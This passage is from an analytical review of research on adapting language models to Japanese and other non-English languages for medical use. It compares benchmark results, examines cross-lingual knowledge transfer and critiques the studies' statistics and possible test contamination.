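All three adapted models did much better on questions about Japan. Swallow also gained 7.5 points on the Japanese version of MMLU-ProX and lost almost nothing in English.

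ELYZA's version of the model closed the gap between Japanese and English on MMLU-ProX mostly by getting worse in English. The original model scored 7.5 points lower in Japanese than in English, and ELYZA's version scored 1.2 points higher in Japanese. The Japanese score rose by only 1.7 points, while the English score fell by 7.0.

ABEJA's model lost 43 points on Japanese mathematics. Takase and Honda take this as a sign that continued pretraining can damage performance in the target language. But the same model improved on the English versions of the problems, so it could still calculate. Its Japanese score may have fallen because it wrote its answers in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

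A fourth model, Bakeneko, scored 13.9 points higher on the Japanese exam than the Qwen base model it came from, which had no instruction tuning. Alibaba's instruction-tuned version scored 10.2 points higher than the same base model, so most of Bakeneko's apparent gain may not come from training on Japanese text.

An earlier comparison of 35 models, *Why We Build Local Large Language Models* (2024), found a similar split between local knowledge and general skills. Among smaller models, those with continued pretraining on Japanese tended to beat English ones on Japanese tests, especially question answering and translation into Japanese. The exceptions were arithmetic and writing code.

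### Whether adaptation is cheaper

Developers usually adapt an existing model because they expect it to cost less than training a new one. Takase and Honda dispute the large savings reported in several studies, including *Continual Pre-Training for Cross-Lingual LLM Adaptation* (2024).

They measured training compute as the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens. The adapted models scored far higher on questions about Japan than other models trained with similar total compute. When only the compute used on Japanese text was counted, the adapted models scored about the same as models trained from scratch with similar compute. The earlier English training had apparently not reduced the compute they needed to learn about Japan from Japanese text.

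Suppose a base model took 1,000 units of training, nearly all in English, and a developer adds 20 units of Japanese. On Takase and Honda's trend line, a new model trained on only those 20 units of Japanese would do about as well on questions about Japan, but much worse at mathematics, which depends on total training. A hospital that wants both abilities can save a lot of money by starting from a free open model, because somebody else has paid for the first 1,000 units. But it shouldn't expect that earlier training to reduce the amount of Japanese training needed to add local knowledge.

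The line also rises with the logarithm of the amount of Japanese training, so each further gain of the same size requires multiplying that amount. The evidence is too imprecise to rule out a moderate discount, partly because the Japanese shares are estimates.

### Medical text in one language, questions in another

English medical text is plentiful, so training on it would be the easiest remedy if models could then use the facts in other languages. Zhao, Yoshinaga and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Multilingual Knowledge Acquisition Dynamics in Domain Adaptation*, tested whether they can, using llm-jp-3-13B, a Japanese–English model with 13 billion parameters. They trained one copy on English biomedical documents and another on Japanese ones, each for four passes over half a billion tokens. GPT-4.1 then wrote four-option questions about facts in those documents, worded differently from the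 originals.

| Gain in accuracy | After English training | After Japanese training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions in English | 22.1 points | 3.1 points |
| Questions in Japanese | 3.6 points | 18.9 points |

English training helped with the Japanese questions only about a fifth as much as Japanese training did, and Japanese training helped with the English questions about a seventh as much as English training did. These small gains are net of losses, because each model learned to answer some questions in the other language but lost the ability to answer others.

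Even the gains within a language may overstate what the model could write without options to choose from. Late in training, it assigned the correct sentences lower probabilities than before, but its accuracy on fill-in questions kept rising for a while because the probabilities of the wrong options fell further. This would raise a multiple-choice score, but a doctor who asks an open question might not get the right answer. The layer-targeted training in *Bridging the English-Arabic Medical Knowledge Gap* likewise improved multiple-choice scores without improving short written answers.

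Zhao and colleagues then tried to connect the two languages. They mixed the English medical text with an equal amount of other material that didn't contain the tested facts:

- Translations of general web pages and of scientific abstracts outside medicine and chemistry did no better than English medical text alone.
- Japanese medical text on other facts helped a little, as did exercises that linked it to a version in Latin letters.
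- Translations of medical text helped most, but added only around 3% for twice the training cost.

Because the set of non-medical translations was the same size, the comparison shows that the model needed training on medical vocabulary in both languages, not just more bilingual text. General aligned text had worked much better on the invented biographies in CLKT_X, which contain hardly any technical terms.

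### Medical models outside English

Many medical models have been further trained mainly on English. *BRIDGE* (Wu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) tested 95 general and medical models on 87 tasks built from health records, case reports and online consultations in nine languages. English-centred medical models such as MeLLaMA and BioMistral did comparatively badly in languages other than English.

Most medical models also had lower overall scores than their general counterparts. Llama-3.1-8B-UltraMedical scored 20.2 out of 100, compared with 29.0 for the ordinary instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B. MedGemma 27B was an exception, scoring slightly higher than Gemma 3 27B (40.8 compared with 39.9), but that difference could be due to chance.

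These overall scores can't show whether medical training did more harm in other languages than in English, because 40% of the tasks are in English and each language has a different mixture of tasks. One set of questions, about whether one medical statement follows from another, appears in both English and Russian translation. Every model, including the general ones, did better on the English version.

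Wu, Gu and colleagues suggest that many medical models perform poorly because they were built on outdated base models, trained on text from journals instead of patient records, and given too little training on varied instructions. The results with worked examples support the last explanation. Llama3-OpenBioLLM-8B's score rose from 14.2 to 33.1 when the prompt included five examples of the task. Examples can't teach much medicine, so the model had probably misinterpreted the task without them.

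Results on Arabic exam questions vary just as much. Abouzahir and colleagues tested two medical models from the same family as Llama 3.3 70B:

| Accuracy | Arabic | English |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B (general) | 42.1% | 57.6% |
| Meditron 3 70B (medical) | 50.5% | 58.8% |
| Med42-70B (medical) | 33.6% | 53.2% |

Meditron scored 8 points higher than the general model in Arabic, and Med42 scored nearly 9 points lower. Neither was built directly on Llama 3.3, so differences between Llama versions may account for some of the gap. Med42 was also worse in English. Abouzahir and colleagues cite earlier studies in which medical models often scored below their base models in other languages, and others that found the same problem in English. English medical training can therefore lower scores in other languages, but sometimes it has made the model worse overall.

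A model can also improve in every language and still have a large gap between English and the others. On GlobMed-Bench, Yang and colleagues found that the medical model MedGemma 27B scored 64.8%, 6 points more than Gemma 3 27B, and did better in all 12 languages. In *HealMed*, MedGemma 27B's score fell more than Gemma's when the questions changed from English to another language.

### Medical text in the target language

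The obvious alternative is to train on medical text in the users' language, but there is much less of it. In *Leveraging High-Resource English Corpora*, Kobayashi, Wan and colleagues (2025) tested whether machine translation could fill the gap. They trained the same 13-billion-parameter model as Zhao and colleagues on six mixtures of text. All six contained the same core of Japanese and English medical text, and five added research papers in English, in machine-translated Japanese or in both.

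Every model then received the same fine-tuning and was evaluated on 20 Japanese and 7 English medical tests. The averages below combine several measures on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Added to the common core | Japanese tests | English tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.447 | 0.429 |
| Papers translated into Japanese | 0.453 | 0.455 |
| Papers in English | 0.468 | 0.467 |
| Papers in English, plus half the translations | 0.461 | 0.469 |
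| Papers in English, plus all the translations | 0.475 | 0.473 |
| The same, plus textbooks, guidelines and translated abstracts | 0.467 | 0.466 |

The English originals helped more than their Japanese translations, even on Japanese tests. Kobayashi and colleagues suggest that poor translation is the cause. They recommend using both versions, which gave the highest scores, but the evidence for adding translations is weak. Adding half the translations lowered the Japanese average by 0.007, and adding all of them raised it by 0.007. Each mixture was trained only once, so changes of that size may be noise.

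Two differences may explain why training on English papers helped, even though Zhao and colleagues found poor transfer. The collection of papers contained more than 28 billion tokens, so a widely known medical fact would appear in it many times, whereas Zhao and colleagues tested details from particular documents. Several of the Japanese tests are also translations of English ones, including an American licensing exam, so English papers should suit them well.

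On IgakuQA, which comes from Japan's medical licensing exam, only the amount and share of Japanese text were associated with higher scores. Kobayashi and colleagues conclude that models need text with local knowledge. Their training mixtures can't establish this, because most of the added Japanese text was translated international papers, which rarely explain how Japanese health care works. If the effect is real, it may come from practice with Japanese medical terms.

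The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. The correlation for IgakuQA is 0.956 with a *p*-value of 0.003, but it is based on only six mixtures. The published *p*-value matches a calculation that ignores the other variables the analysis controlled for. Accounting for just two of them would raise it to about 0.04. Seven measures of the mixture and 27 tests also give 189 correlations, so a few would look strong by chance.

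A later Japanese project does include plenty of local material. *Building Effective Japanese Medical LLMs with an Open Recipe for Domain Adaptation* (Aizawa, Arase and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on 79.6 billion tokens, including Japanese clinical guidelines and textbooks. The model uses 22 billion parameters at a time and did about as well as open models with 70 billion on tests including the national medical exam. This comparison is useful to a Japanese hospital choosing a model, but it doesn't show how much the local text contributed, because the other models came from different developers.

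### GlobMed's translated exercises

Yang and colleagues trained their models on questions and answers instead of papers. They fine-tuned four small models, the GlobMed-LLMs, on medical exercises in 12 languages. The models have 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, and the two with 4 billion were also trained on worked solutions generated by a larger model, gpt-oss-120B.

| Average accuracy in 12 languages | Before | After | Gain in points | Relative gain |
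|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedGemma-4B | 42.0% | 57.3% | 15.3 | 36% |
| Qwen3-4B | 43.8% | 62.2% | 18.4 | 42% |

Yang and colleagues report an average improvement of nearly 40% over the base models. The gains were especially large in Swahili, Wolof, Yoruba and Zulu, where the best score was more than three times the original. Both models also improved in English, so the narrower gaps didn't come from lower English scores.

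However, the training exercises closely resemble the test. Before translation, the training set had 31,180 items, and 29,957 of them (96%) came from the same six collections as the test questions. The test questions were separate, but a model could still learn the format and recurring patterns of each collection.

In one published example, a model must judge whether a statement about plasmin, an enzyme that dissolves blood clots, contradicts a research summary. The statement repeatedly has "AKT-induced", apparently in place of the substance name "plasminogen", and the correct answer is "contradiction". A model trained on thousands of similar items might learn to spot odd substitutions without learning anything about blood clots.

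The translations raise a similar problem because the same system translated the training and test questions, so a model may partly have learned that system's Zulu. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that translation quality may vary, particularly in lower-resource languages, and that translation may still introduce bias. They also note that their models had no multilingual medical pretraining. Translated exercises can teach general medicine and its vocabulary, but not South African prescribing rules that were missing from the English and Spanish originals.

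### Judging a claimed repair

Suppose a developer trains a model on Swedish pharmacy texts and reports a gain of 10 points in Swedish. To find the cause, an evaluator would need three more copies of the starting model. One gets no extra training, and the other two are each trained on an equal number of tokens to the developer's model, one on general Swedish text and the other on English pharmacy text. All four models then receive identical instruction tuning. The scores below are invented.

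| Extra training | Pharmacology, in Swedish | Sweden's prescribing rules, in Swedish | Pharmacology, in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 45% | 75% |
| General Swedish text | 66% | 48% | 74% |
| English pharmacy text | 63% | 45% | 80% |
| Swedish pharmacy text | 70% | 62% | 73% |

Training the model on Swedish pharmacy text raises its Swedish pharmacology score by 10 points, but general Swedish text raises it by 6, so only 4 points come from the professional content. On prescribing rules, Swedish pharmacy text raises the score by 17 points, 14 of which come from the professional content. English pharmacy text raises Swedish scores slightly but raises English scores more, so the gap between the two languages widens from 15 to 17 points. Swedish pharmacy text narrows the 15-point gap by 12 points, to 3, but 2 of those 12 points come from a drop in English scores.

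The general Swedish text has to exclude pharmacy, as Zhao and colleagues excluded medicine and chemistry from their scientific translations. The test questions should come from a native Swedish exam that supplied no training material, and some should require written answers. The evaluator should also search the training text for copies of the questions. Training each version several times would show how much the scores vary by chance, although few teams can afford to repeat training on billions of tokens.

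The evaluator should also ask the model about Finland's prescribing rules in Swedish, which is an official language there too. If training on Swedish pharmacy texts lowers its score on these questions, the model may have started applying Sweden's rules to Finnish patients.
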